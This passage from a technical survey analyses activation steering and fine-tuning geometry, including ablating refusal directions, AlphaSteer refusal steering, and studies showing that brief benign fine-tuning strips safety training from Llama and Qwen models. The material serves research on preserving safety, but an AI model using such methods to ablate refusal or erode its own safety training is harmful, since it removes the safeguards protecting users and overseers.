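Even when tasks use separate features, the result depends on the linear approximation. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(wx − 1) with w = 0.5, and task 1's input is x = 1. Then wx − 1 = −0.5, and the neuron returns 0. A slightly different w would give the same output, so task 1 doesn't count as using this feature, and task 2 can change it. If task 2 raises w to 1.5, the neuron returns 0.5 on task 1's input, although the linear approximation predicts no change.

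## Steering along orthogonal directions

The methods in the last three sections edit a model's weights. Steering instead edits its activations while it runs, usually to strengthen or weaken a behavior across all its answers. Such an edit changes the activation on nearly every input, so researchers who don't want to affect a second behavior often make the steering direction orthogonal to that behavior's direction. This is orthogonal-change protection, so it holds only at the layer where the edit takes place.

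### Adding a vector and removing a direction

To find a steering vector, researchers commonly run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in the behavior of interest, then subtract the average activation for one set from the average for the other. They can use the resulting vector v in two ways:

h′ = h + αv (addition)

h′ = h − v̂v̂ᵀh (directional ablation)

where v̂ is v scaled to length one. Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, and a negative α weakens the behavior. Ablation sets the reading along v to zero, whatever it was before. For example, let v = (0, 1). Adding −2v turns (3, 4) into (3, 2) and (3, 1) into (3, −1), while ablation turns both into (3, 0).

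Wollschläger and colleagues follow common practice and apply both operations at every token, but they add a vector at only one layer and ablate a direction at every layer. Later layers can amplify or undo the addition. Repeated ablation keeps the activation's component along v at zero throughout the network, because it deletes whatever each layer writes in that direction. Neither operation controls what the layers write along other directions.

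### Two orthogonal directions for refusal

To test whether orthogonal directions are independent, Wollschläger and colleagues used the two refusal directions from the opening section. The first was the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They found the second, which is orthogonal to the first, by gradient descent. On 128 harmful instructions, they measured the cosine between each direction and the last token's activation at each layer, once in a normal run and once while ablating the other direction.

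Ablating either direction lowered the activations' cosine similarity with the other in the later layers. Similar interactions appeared in further models on a larger set of prompts. Each ablation leaves the component along the other direction unchanged when it is applied, so the later layers must cause the drop.

Ablating v can change how closely a later activation aligns with r, even when v and r are orthogonal. For example, suppose an activation's three coordinates are its component along v, its component along r, and everything else, and the next layer adds ReLU(component along v) to the component along r. Without ablation, (2, 1, 4) becomes (2, 3, 4), which has a cosine of 0.56 with r. With v ablated, the layer receives (0, 1, 4) and adds nothing, so the cosine with r is 0.24.

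### Representational independence

Wollschläger and colleagues propose a stricter standard than orthogonality. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at each of those layers,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x with μ ablated, λ)

and the same holds with λ and μ exchanged. The ablated run applies the ablation at every layer, so the comparison includes anything that earlier layers did differently because of it.

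Almost no pair of directions meets this standard if it is taken literally. Ablating v leaves the activation's component along r unchanged but shortens the activation. The cosine with r is that component divided by the activation's length, so ablation multiplies it by 1/√(1 − c²), where c is the cosine between the activation and v. For c = 0.3, the increase is about 5%. In the example, the cosine with r rises from 0.22 to 0.24 before the next layer processes the activation. The cosine stays the same only if the activation has no component along v or none along r.

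This flaw doesn't explain the experimental result, though. Shortening the activation moves the cosine away from zero, but the observed cosines fell. The later layers must have more than offset the increase, either by writing less along the other direction or by adding more of something else.

The researchers use the standard as a target rather than an exact condition, adding the squared changes in cosine to the loss when they search for a new direction. In Gemma 2 2B, this produced a direction that still affected refusal. Ablating either this direction or the original one barely changed the representation of the other. The penalty covers only the first 90% of the layers, because applying it closer to the output constrained the model too much. It therefore doesn't enforce independence in the last layers.

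The standard also covers only representations, so edits to two directions that meet it can still interact in their effects on the model's behavior. Suppose two representationally independent directions both have a reading of 1 and feed the ReLU neuron from the earlier example. Removing either one lowers the neuron's output from 0.5 to 0, and removing the other as well has no further effect.

### Steering personality traits

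With personality traits, researchers can measure side effects directly in a model's answers. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) steered two 8-billion-parameter models, one from the Llama 3 family and one from Mistral, toward and away from each of the "Big Five" traits. They asked the steered models interview questions based on a standard personality questionnaire, and GPT-4o-mini rated the answers for all five traits on a scale from 1 to 5. The shift in a trait is its rating when the model was steered toward the target trait minus its rating when the model was steered away from the target, so no shift can exceed 4 points.

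The five original directions overlapped considerably. The researchers compared them with five treatments that reduce or remove the overlap:

- Whitening adjusts all five directions together. The paper calls this treatment soft, but it left practically no overlap.
- Gram–Schmidt orthogonalization takes the directions in order and subtracts from each its overlap with the earlier ones.
- Selective orthogonalization does this only for pairs with a cosine above 0.5.
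- Soft projection removes only half of the overlap for such pairs.
- Full orthonormalization makes all five directions exactly orthogonal without favoring any of them.

The table gives the target shift, followed by the largest shift in any other trait.

| Trait steered | Llama, original | Llama, orthonormal | Mistral, original | Mistral, orthonormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 / −3.5 | 2.9 / −3.0 | 3.3 / 3.3 | 3.1 / 2.8 |
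| Conscientiousness | 2.9 / −2.9 | 2.9 / 2.6 | 2.2 / −2.0 | 2.4 / 2.0 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 / −3.1 | 3.0 / −2.5 | 3.1 / 3.3 | 3.3 / 3.0 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 / 2.8 | 3.7 / −3.1 | 2.7 / −3.3 | 2.8 / −2.3 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 / −3.1 | 3.2 / −3.1 | 0.7 / −1.2 | −0.1 / −1.1 |

Steering Llama toward openness lowered neuroticism more than it raised openness. After full orthonormalization, the drop in neuroticism was still slightly larger than the rise in openness. Averaged over the five traits, orthonormalization reduced the largest unintended shift from 3.1 to 2.9 points in Llama and from 2.6 to 2.2 in the Mistral model, while the target shifts hardly changed. Removing the geometric overlap therefore reduced the interference a little, but most of it remained.

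Gram–Schmidt gave a stranger result in Llama, where steering toward extraversion lowered it by 3.1 points. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the method processes the traits, but a sign flip introduced by the software is a more likely cause. Gram–Schmidt itself cannot make a vector point against its original direction, because the inner product of the original vector and what remains of it equals the squared length of the remainder, which is never negative.

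Fluency also fell. When Llama was steered toward openness, its fluency rating fell from 5.0 with the original directions to about 4.4 after full orthonormalization. When it was steered away from openness, the rating fell from 3.8 to about 2.8. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that orthogonalization removes shared components that the model needs for fluent text. However, the decline may have a different cause, because fluency fell by about as much under selective orthogonalization, which left cosines of up to 0.47 between directions, and the ratings for the original directions come from an earlier paper.

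The Big Five traits are only modestly correlated in people, so that correlation can't easily explain unintended shifts as large as the intended ones. It could still cause some unintended shift. If text by open-minded people tends to sound calm, a model that imitates such people more closely should become less neurotic, whichever directions are used to steer it.

A more serious concern is that some of the interference in the table could come from the judge's ratings and not from the steered model. A single model rated everything, and it may have inferred one trait from another, as people do when they assume that a friendly person is also reliable. The published averages are multiples of 1/10 when openness is steered, 1/9 for conscientiousness and agreeableness, and 1/8 for extraversion and neuroticism. These denominators match the number of questions per trait in the standard 44-item questionnaire,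 so the judge probably rated neuroticism under openness steering from the answers to just ten questions about openness.

The interference, if real, could occur even if every layer were linear. Orthonormalization makes the steering vectors orthogonal to one another, but steering one trait leaves the others unchanged only if its vector is orthogonal to the directions used to read out the other traits. The study didn't test whether the vectors meet this condition.

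### Hundreds of orthogonal vectors with the same effect

Orthogonal steering vectors can also have the same effect. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (2024), a blog post from a research training program, describes an experiment with Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose activations have 2,048 dimensions. The author started with a vector of length 7 that made the model answer in computer code when added at layer 8. The author recorded the average activation this produced at layer 16, then used gradient descent to find another vector that produced the same activation there. After every step, a projection made the new vector orthogonal to all the previous ones.

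Repeating the search gave 1,558 vectors before the remaining ones shrank to zero. Nearly all of the vectors up to somewhere in the 800s made the model respond with code, mostly in Python but sometimes in JavaScript. The author mainly examined outputs for a single request that the model normally refuses, but reports that the effect carried over to other kinds of prompts.

The new vectors were much longer than the original, at about 20, and stopped working when the author shortened them to 7. The average of the first 20 vectors was also too short to produce code. The average of n orthogonal vectors of length 20 has length 20/√n, or about 4.5 for n = 20, and even a single vector doesn't work at that length. When the author multiplied the average by √n to restore its length, the model wrote code again, so the failure of the unscaled average isn't evidence that the vectors don't combine.

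One explanation is that the model stores several copies of common concepts, so that it could use whichever copy interferes least with everything else it has to represent. The author doubts that it would need 800 copies for this. The theory also predicts fewer vectors for rarer concepts, and plots of the model's output probabilities seemed to confirm this at first. But a closer look at the outputs also revealed about 800 vectors that made the model answer like an alien species or pose a science problem.

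Another explanation is that these vectors push the model's activations to values that never occur naturally and happen to make it write code. The vectors are long, which supports this, although nothing in the search discouraged long vectors. A direct test would be to let the model write code without steering and check whether its activations contain the vectors.

It's also possible that only one direction matters and that each vector combines a small push along it with a large component that has no effect on later layers. If a layer's output depends only on the first coordinate, the orthogonal vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have exactly the same effect. But with many vectors, the typical push must be small relative to the vector's length. The squared cosines between one direction and a set of orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1, so for 800 vectors the typical cosine is at most 0.035. A typical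 vector of length 20 then pushes by at most about 0.7 along that direction.

That would explain why the new vectors had to be so long. But a random vector of length 20 would reach a push of 0.7 about one time in twenty, so under this theory random vectors should quite often make the model write code. In a follow-up test, random vectors led to clearly different activations at layer 16, while the code vectors led to similar ones. A purely linear, single-direction account therefore seems unlikely, and the nonlinear layers in between are probably much of the reason the orthogonal inputs produce similar activations.

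*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) extends the idea of ignored directions. Let J be the matrix of how the model's output scores respond to small changes in the activation. To first order, adding a steering vector v with strength α changes the scores by αJv. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, so we can't tell from behavior alone which of them is the "true" direction. The proof covers only this linear approximation and requires that J map some nonzero vectors to zero.

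They tested this by adding random orthogonal vectors to steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. Classifiers rated the outputs on 100 prompts. The ratings moved by an average of 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations, which counts as negligible. In a larger test with 50 random vectors per trait, the average for sentiment was somewhat higher, at 0.27 and 0.29. The random vectors had length one, so small effects are unsurprising if the steering vectors were much longer.

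Venkatesh and Kurapath also found small differences between the effects of vectors from two extraction methods, although the cosines between the vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. The pair with a cosine of −0.54 was for sentiment in Llama. If one of these vectors made the text more positive, the other should make it more negative. They had about the same effect, which may mean that neither did much at the strength used.

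The weaknesses of this second study don't affect the main result of the code experiment, which is that a right angle between two steering vectors is no evidence that they control different behaviors.

### Leaving harmless prompts unchanged

A steering edit can have zero-change protection if it is meant to act on only some inputs. Refusal is a good case, since a model should refuse harmful requests and answer the rest. Adding a refusal vector to every activation makes the model refuse both. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed vector with one that depends on the activation:

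h′ = h + λΔh

The method requires ΔH = 0, where the columns of H are the activations of harmless prompts. It enforces this with a projection onto the null space, as AlphaEdit does. Within that constraint, it fits Δ by least squares so that Δh is close to the refusal vector r when h comes from a harmful prompt.

The AlphaEdit example applies here too. If the harmless activation is (1, 0) and the harmful one is (0.6, 0.8), Δh is zero for the first and r for the second, so steering leaves the harmless activation unchanged at any strength λ. But if a harmless prompt outside H has the activation (0.8, 0.6), its Δh is 0.75r.

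The table compares AlphaSteer with adding r everywhere. The first score is the share of adversarial prompts that the model refused, averaged across seven types of prompt. Utility is the average score on four tests of instruction following, mathematics and willingness to answer safe questions.

| Model | Steering | Adversarial prompts refused | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 48.0% | 67.1 |
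| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal vector | 100.0% | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 20.6% | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Refusal vector | 100.0% | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 75.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 24.7% | 63.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Refusal vector | 99.4% | 2.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlphaSteer | 98.2% | 62.4 |

AlphaSteer kept nearly all of the refusal vector's benefit while barely reducing utility. It also did better than a method that adds the vector only when a prompt resembles known harmful ones. That method scored zero on both mathematics tests in all three models, apparently because it misclassified the problems as harmful requests.

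The protection is approximate here too, because Sheng and colleagues treat a set percentage of the smallest eigenvalues as zero. Some leakage was to be expected on safe questions that sound dangerous, since their activations probably resemble those of harmful questions. With AlphaSteer, the share of these safe questions that the models answered fell by only 1.2 to 2.8 points, whereas the plain refusal vector lowered it from 92.4% to 4.0% in Llama. AlphaSteer needs only one matrix per layer, so its leakage doesn't build up as AlphaEdit's does over thousands of edits.

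The null space is computed from activations at the last token of each prompt, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the tokens of a long answer. The approach also can't make a model more polite or more open in general, because such an edit has no set of inputs on which the model's behavior should stay the same.

### Steering several attributes at once

When several edits should affect the same answers, the usual approach is to keep their directions apart. MAT-Steer, which Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, introduced, learns a steering vector θₜ for each attribute and adds

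Σ Gₜ(h) θₜ

to the activation h. The gate Gₜ(h) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the token. One penalty in the training loss makes the vectors more orthogonal. Two others push the gates toward zero, one on activations that already show the desired attribute and one on the rest, so that few vectors act on any given token. Finally, the method rescales the activation to its original length.

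MAT-Steer raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 49.9% to 61.9% on a test of truthfulness, from 48.1% to 57.6% on one of toxicity, and from 51.8% to 60.3% on one of bias. It did better than nine alternatives, including fine-tuning. On truthfulness, however, the orthogonality penalty helped less than either of the penalties on the gates, which control where each vector acts. The basic training objective alone reached 53.8%. Adding the orthogonality penalty raised this to 54.4%, while adding one gate penalty raised it to 55.5% and adding the other raised it to 56.7%. A fairer test of orthogonality would measure all three attributes, since the penalty is meant to stop them from conflicting.

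*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi et al., 2026) collects the directions for all the attributes into one subspace, without requiring those directions to be orthogonal to one another. It splits each activation into a part inside that subspace and an orthogonal remainder, and changes only the part inside. It turns that part toward the attributes the activation currently opposes, without changing its length.

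Suppose the first two coordinates are the readings for two attributes, and the activation is (−3, −4, 2). ORBIT turns it into (3, 4, 2), leaving the third coordinate and the vector's length unchanged. Keeping the length fixed avoids the problem from the normalization example, where a longer vector shrank every other reading. ORBIT makes this change just before every attention and MLP block, but the blocks can still mix what they receive.

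The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini to rate attributes from 0 to 10. The table shows average ratings for steering toward two personality traits at once. The traits came from a set that included humor, empathy and deception.

| Model | Unsteered | Adding the vectors | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.8 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.4 |

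Coherence fell by only 3 to 4 points out of 100. A second judge, from a different model family, rescored the Qwen results for these traits and ranked the methods in the same order for two and three targets, so these findings depend less on one judge than those of the personality study.

Rotation accounts for only part of the improvement. ORBIT also has an optional step that adds a vector inside the subspace after the rotation. In a separate test on Qwen with two traits, the average rating was 2.4 without this step and 3.5 with it, so ordinary addition seems to produce more than half of the gain.

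Ghasemi and colleagues also tried making the edits orthogonal directly. They rotated the activation for one attribute, then for the next, keeping only the part of the second change perpendicular to the first attribute's plane. When they targeted empathy and sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, empathy rose from 6.8 to 7.3 or 7.6, depending on the order, but sycophancy hardly moved from 1.9. Removing the overlap between successive edits therefore didn't make both of them work. ORBIT, which plans the change jointly, raised empathy to 8.8 and sycophancy to 3.4.

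The comparisons with MAT-Steer are less clear. On the personality traits, MAT-Steer barely changed the ratings. When both methods were used to make Llama 3 8B more helpful, coherent and concise, MAT-Steer left it worse than the unsteered model on all three, while ORBIT matched or improved on the unsteered model. But Nguyen and colleagues report that, on the same dataset, a judge preferred MAT-Steer to every alternative. The two studies used different models and slightly different goals, and each reported better results for its own method.

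Joint planning doesn't remove conflicts between attributes either. When ORBIT steered Llama 3.2 3B toward three tones of voice at once, the rating of the weakest tone fell by about a point on average, as it did with plain addition. Some pairs of tones conflict, such as concise and expert, whose directions had a cosine of −0.45 at layer 14. These angles also change with depth, so a pair that is nearly orthogonal at one layer can be strongly opposed at another.

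## Curvature and drift during training

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, but fine-tuning changes them over hundreds or thousands of steps. An update that starts out orthogonal to everything safety depends on may not stay orthogonal, because the gradient changes direction as the weights move. The resulting damage depends on how sharply the losses curve, whether a method projects every step or relies on the first step being orthogonal, and whether safety has its own directions to protect.

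### Why a random update should do no harm

High-dimensional geometry gives a reason to expect fine-tuning to be safe. Suppose safety depends on only d directions in the space of a model's n weights. If an update points in a random direction, the expected share of its squared length that falls inside the subspace they span is d/n. For d = 100 and n = one billion, that share is one ten-millionth, so the component inside the subspace has about 0.03% of the update's length.

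Springer and colleagues turn this into a prediction about damage. They measure the damage to a skill, such as refusing harmful requests, by how far the model's probabilities for the desired responses move. For a small weight change Δ, this is approximately

½ΔᵀFΔ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, here computed from the gradients of the log-probabilities of responses. Its eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are the most sensitive directions. A random update of length η does an average damage of η²/2 times the mean eigenvalue. If 100 of a billion directions have an eigenvalue of 1 and the rest are flat, this is ten million times less than the damage from an equally long step straight along a sensitive direction.

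Real fine-tuning is much more harmful than this. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training until it answered none of the harmful requests in a standard test. They then fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary instructions for about 25 steps. After this, the version trained with 256 extra safety examples gave unsafe answers to 85.7% of the harmful requests.

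The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning updates follow a gradient rather than random directions, and that gradient may overlap with the sensitive directions from the start. Springer and colleagues are more interested in the case where there is no overlap at first.

### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer and colleagues describe a situation in which fine-tuning begins orthogonal to the sensitive directions and still moves into them. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights, and let ∇g be the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

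- Low-rank sensitivity: nearly all of the curvature in F lies in d directions, each with an eigenvalue of at least λ.
- Initial orthogonality: g has almost no component along these directions.
- Curvature coupling: the vector (∇g)g does have a component along them, of size at least γ once each direction is weighted by its sharpness.

The vector (∇g)g describes how the path of training bends. If t is the training time (roughly the learning rate times the number of steps), the weights after a short time have moved by

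−tg + (t²/2)(∇g)g + terms of order t³

The first term contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions, so the displacement there grows as t². Damage depends on the square of this displacement, so it grows as t⁴, and doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

Two weights, x and y, are enough to show the effect. Both start at 0, the fine-tuning loss is −x − xy, and the safety loss is ½y². The gradient of the fine-tuning loss is (−1 − y, −x). At the start this is (−1, 0), which is orthogonal to the sensitive direction y. Training first increases x, but once x is positive, the gradient has a component along y, so training increases y too. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2, so the safety loss is about t⁴/8. It is 0.0000125 at t = 0.1 and 16 times as large, 0.0002, at t = 0.2.

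### Limits of the quartic law

The derivation assumes that training follows the gradient continuously, without noise or an optimizer such as Adam, and that t is small. It also assumes that the original model is optimal on the skill, so the safety loss has no slope at the start. An appendix replaces this with the weaker assumption that the damage is at least the quadratic form above, minus a third-order error. If safety training stopped short of an optimum, the safety loss could change in proportion to t, long before any quartic effect became visible.

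The proof also has a gap. It subtracts an error term of order t³ from the quartic term, and the error is larger when t is small (at t = 0.1, t³ is ten times t⁴), so the bound doesn't establish quartic growth.

Changing the example shows that the gap matters. Suppose the safety loss is ½(y − x²/2)² instead of ½y². The curvature at the start is the same, so all three parts of the condition still hold. But y and x²/2 are both about t²/2 and nearly cancel, so the loss grows only as t⁸. At t = 0.2 it is about 2 × 10⁻⁸, ten thousand times smaller than in the original example.

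The cancellation happens because the sensitive direction rotates. It starts as (0, 1) and becomes (−x, 1) as x grows, while the training path bends almost exactly enough to stay at right angles to it. Springer and colleagues say in their main text that such rotation affects only constant factors and lower-order corrections. In their appendix, however, they subtract a rotation term that also grows as t², and they recover the quartic law only by assuming that curvature coupling outweighs this term. Quartic growth is therefore a plausible but not inevitable consequence of curvature coupling.

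### Measured overlap and measured harm

The experiments test other parts of the theory. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven datasets, then had another model rate the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table shows the average ratings for five of the datasets.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3, all weights | Qwen3, adapters | Llama 3.2, all weights | Llama 3.2, adapters |
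|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 instructions selected to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Fine-tuning on harmless data made one model much less safe but hardly affected the other's safety. Training Llama with adapters on mathematics or summaries left it as safe as before. These two results don't support Springer and colleagues' statement that every kind of fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

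To test whether sensitivity was low-rank, they estimated F from 100 safe responses and found that a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. Some concentration was inevitable, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues.

They then computed an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, from the weight changes. When they trained all the weights, the score was generally higher for the harmful and deceptively harmless datasets than for the benign ones. But it didn't clearly separate the selected instructions from benign data, and the mathematics dataset, which was in the low-overlap group, made Qwen3 almost as harmful as bad medical advice did. When they trained adapters instead, the score was a poor indicator of harmfulness.

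These results support the idea that harm depends partly on movement in sharp directions. But the score is calculated from the finished weight change, so it can't show whether the path of the weights started orthogonal and then bent. Springer and colleagues didn't measure γ or how harm grew over time, and they say the necessary second-order calculation takes too much computation to be practical.

The law also could not hold for long. Guo and colleagues found a lower rate of unsafe answers after training on 5,000 instructions (74.8%) than after training on 100 (85.7%).

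### Projecting every step

The drift that Springer and colleagues describe can occur only if training updates are free to move into the sensitive subspace. If a method removes the component of every step along a fixed subspace, the total displacement in that subspace is zero, however curved the fine-tuning loss is. In the original example, freezing y keeps the safety loss at exactly 0. Gradient Projection Memory and OrthAlign project throughout training, so the t² drift into their protected directions doesn't occur. Springer and colleagues' claim that curvature returns training to sensitive regions despite null-space projection therefore applies only if the projection is out of date or incomplete.

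A fixed projection becomes outdated when the sensitive subspace rotates. In the modified example, freezing y still lets x grow as t, so the safety loss is again quartic, ½(t²/2)² = t⁴/8. At t = 0.2, projected training does ten thousand times more damage than unprojected training did. Recomputing the sensitive direction as the weights move would solve this. If every step is orthogonal to the current direction (−x, 1), y − x²/2 stays at 0 in the limit of very small steps.

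Leftover curvature is harder to avoid. Suppose x also has a small curvature of 0.01, which adds 0.005x² to the safety loss. The projection still allows movement along x because the curvature along y is 100 times as large, and x moves in proportion to t rather than t². At t = 0.1, the leftover curvature adds 0.00005 to the loss, four times as much as the quartic term. It stays larger than the quartic term until t = 0.2. In a model with billions of weights, the effects of many such slightly curved directions could add up.

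*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) introduces a method that trains a model for safety while projecting the safety gradient away from gradient directions that represent general abilities. Because these directions rotate during training, the method recomputes them at regular intervals. Like Orthogonal Gradient Descent, it guarantees protection only to first order, and the guarantee also weakens between recomputations and with noise in the gradients.

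Even a fixed projection works only if the method applies it to the actual weight update. As an earlier section showed, Adam rescales each entry of a gradient separately, which can undo a projection. In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) protected the strongest 99% of singular directions in the weight matrices of Qwen2.5 0.5B, then trained the model with Adam for 60 steps on eight examples. They measured how much of the weight change fell in protected directions and how much the loss rose on ordinary sentences.

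| What the method projects | Weight change in protected directions | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 13.0 |
| The gradient, before Adam | 69% | 0.72 |
| The gradient and Adam's step | 0% | 3.28 |
| Adam's step only | 0% | 0.13 |

Projecting only the gradient left most of the change in protected directions, so a method that appears to project every step may not do so. The methods in the last two rows both kept the protected directions completely fixed, yet one did 25 times as much damage as the other, and more than the method that leaked 69%. The damage must come from movement in the supposedly free directions. Adam probably made these movements larger, because it tends to restore the size of a gradient that a projection has shrunk.

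Chavan and colleagues therefore project Adam's step, in a method called Subspace Tuning. With it, Qwen3 models with 8 billion or more parameters stayed within about 1% of their original performance on general benchmarks after training on science questions. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered their scores by 30 to 40 points. The benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following, but not refusal.

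Recomputing the protected directions every ten steps helped the models learn the new task but lowered retention by about 3 to 5 points. The rotation example would suggest the opposite. Retention fell because Subspace Tuning protects the strongest directions of the current weights, whatever their effect on the old behavior. Its updates don't change the protected directions or their strengths, so recomputing can release one only if training has made a new direction stronger. The method then protects the new learning instead of the old.

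### Does safety have its own subspace?

Each of these projections requires a subspace to protect. To protect safety without hindering other learning, that subspace must be one that other tasks don't need. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models and didn't find one.

For each model, they subtracted the weights before alignment training from the weights afterward and took the main directions of the difference as the candidate subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples and kept only the part of the weight change that lay in the candidate subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, this part should produce much of the harmful behavior but little of the improvement in mathematics.

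The table gives mathematics accuracy, then harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, when they kept half of the directions.

| Model | No change | Main half | Random half | Full change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47%, 1.55 | 55%, 1.80 | 52%, 1.68 | 60%, 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61%, 1.47 | 65%, 1.69 | 64%, 1.57 | 73%, 1.99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74%, 1.30 | 75%, 1.60 | 75%, 1.48 | 81%, 1.96 |

In the smallest model, keeping the main directions of alignment preserved more of both the harm and the mathematics accuracy than keeping random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a large effect in these directions. Removing them reduced mathematics accuracy faster than removing random ones, with no extra reduction in harm.

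The 7-billion-parameter model fits this conclusion less well. Its main directions carried more of the harm than random ones did, but no more of the mathematics. This held whether the researchers kept a quarter or three quarters of the directions. The differences are small, at 0.12 to 0.16 points, but they mean that larger models could have a partly separate safety subspace.

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of different weight changes. In the aligned models, harmful fine-tuning overlapped most with useful fine-tuning, not with the alignment update it was undoing. This is good evidence against using simple filters that delete whatever part of an update resembles alignment.

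Their test on activations is less convincing, because overlap between main directions doesn't show that two kinds of prompt are hard to separate. In the test, the main directions for harmful and useful prompts overlapped more than chance would predict, and two sets of harmful prompts didn't always overlap more with each other than with useful ones. For example, suppose harmful prompts give the activations (2, 1) and (−2, 1), and useful prompts give (2, −1) and (−2, −1). Both sets have the same main directions and span the whole plane, so they overlap completely, yet the sign of the second coordinate separates them perfectly. AlphaSteer raises refusals while sparing harmless prompts, which suggests that real activations contain some separation of this kind.

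Guo and colleagues, by contrast, found that safety is concentrated in few directions. They estimated the Fisher matrix for Llama 3.1 8B from refusals of harmful requests, and again from answers to science questions. Among the 64 largest eigenvalues in each part of the network, the top one averaged 49% of the total for safety and 27% for science. In the second-to-last layer, its share was 72% for safety and 22% for science. A standard rule for counting important eigenvalues gave about 8 directions for safety and about 11 for science.

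The two findings are compatible. Guo and colleagues' measurements show that only a few directions strongly affect refusal, but they don't show whether other abilities also depend on those directions. Ponkshe and colleagues derived their subspaces from how far training moved the weights, which isn't the same as sensitivity, since training can move weights far in directions that have little effect. Some of the concentration that Guo and colleagues measured may also come from the data, because refusals tend to use similar wording, which probably makes their gradients more alike than those of answers to varied science questions.

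Guo and colleagues also tracked curvature during training. Safety training reduced the largest eigenvalue by a factor of roughly 100 in most layers. In one weight matrix of the last layer, the eigenvalue rose again by a factor of 11.2 after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions, compared with 1.2 after fine-tuning on science data. A map of sensitive directions made before fine-tuning can therefore be wrong about their importance soon afterward. The experiment measured only the size of the curvature, so it doesn't show whether the directions rotated.

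The sharper curvature that Guo and colleagues interpret as a cause of the model's fragility may instead be a symptom of it. Their estimate uses the gradient of the log-probability of a fixed refusal, which shrinks as the refusal becomes more likely. In the simplest case, where a single score gives the probability p of refusing, the squared gradient is (1 − p)², so it rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 as p falls from 0.99 to 0.9. The estimated curvature will therefore be sharper for a model that has begun to refuse less, whatever the cause.

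Another of their experiments concerns initial orthogonality. They ranked ordinary instructions by how closely each one's gradient matched the gradient of harmful training, then fine-tuned only on the 100 that matched least. The model with 256 extra safety examples then gave unsafe answers 54.2% of the time, compared with 83.0% after fine-tuning on random instructions. A second ranking method gave 61.8%. Choosing data by its initial gradient reduced the damage, but most of it remained. One would expect this if training bends toward harm later, but also if the selected gradients overlapped with sensitive directions that the harmful reference gradient missed.

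Training on only ten safety examples restored the refusal behavior, bringing the rate of unsafe answers back to 0%. As in the work on spurious forgetting, fine-tuning seems to have disrupted the model's use of what it had learned without erasing it.

### Editing along low-curvature directions

If the directions that matter for safety also matter for other abilities, an editor can protect the abilities themselves by using curvature to find where the weights may move. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) does this for knowledge editing. It reduces the loss on the new facts while confining the gradient to directions in which the loss on a sample of Wikipedia text has little curvature.

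The usual measure of curvature, the Hessian of the loss on that text, is adequate only if the model sits at a minimum. Otherwise the loss also has a slope, and a step in a flat direction can still change it to first order. Language models rarely finish training at an exact minimum. Ikram and colleagues therefore use a Bregman divergence, which takes the change in the loss and subtracts the part that the loss's slope with respect to the outputs would predict. This quantity is zero and has no slope at the original weights, whether or not training had finished. For a small weight change, it is approximately ½ΔᵀGΔ, where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix

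G = average of JᵀHJ

Here J measures how the model's output scores change with each weight, and H is the curvature of the loss as a function of those scores. For the standard language-model loss, G equals the Fisher matrix for the same text. A direction v is flat if Jv = 0, because moving the weights along v then doesn't change the outputs to first order.

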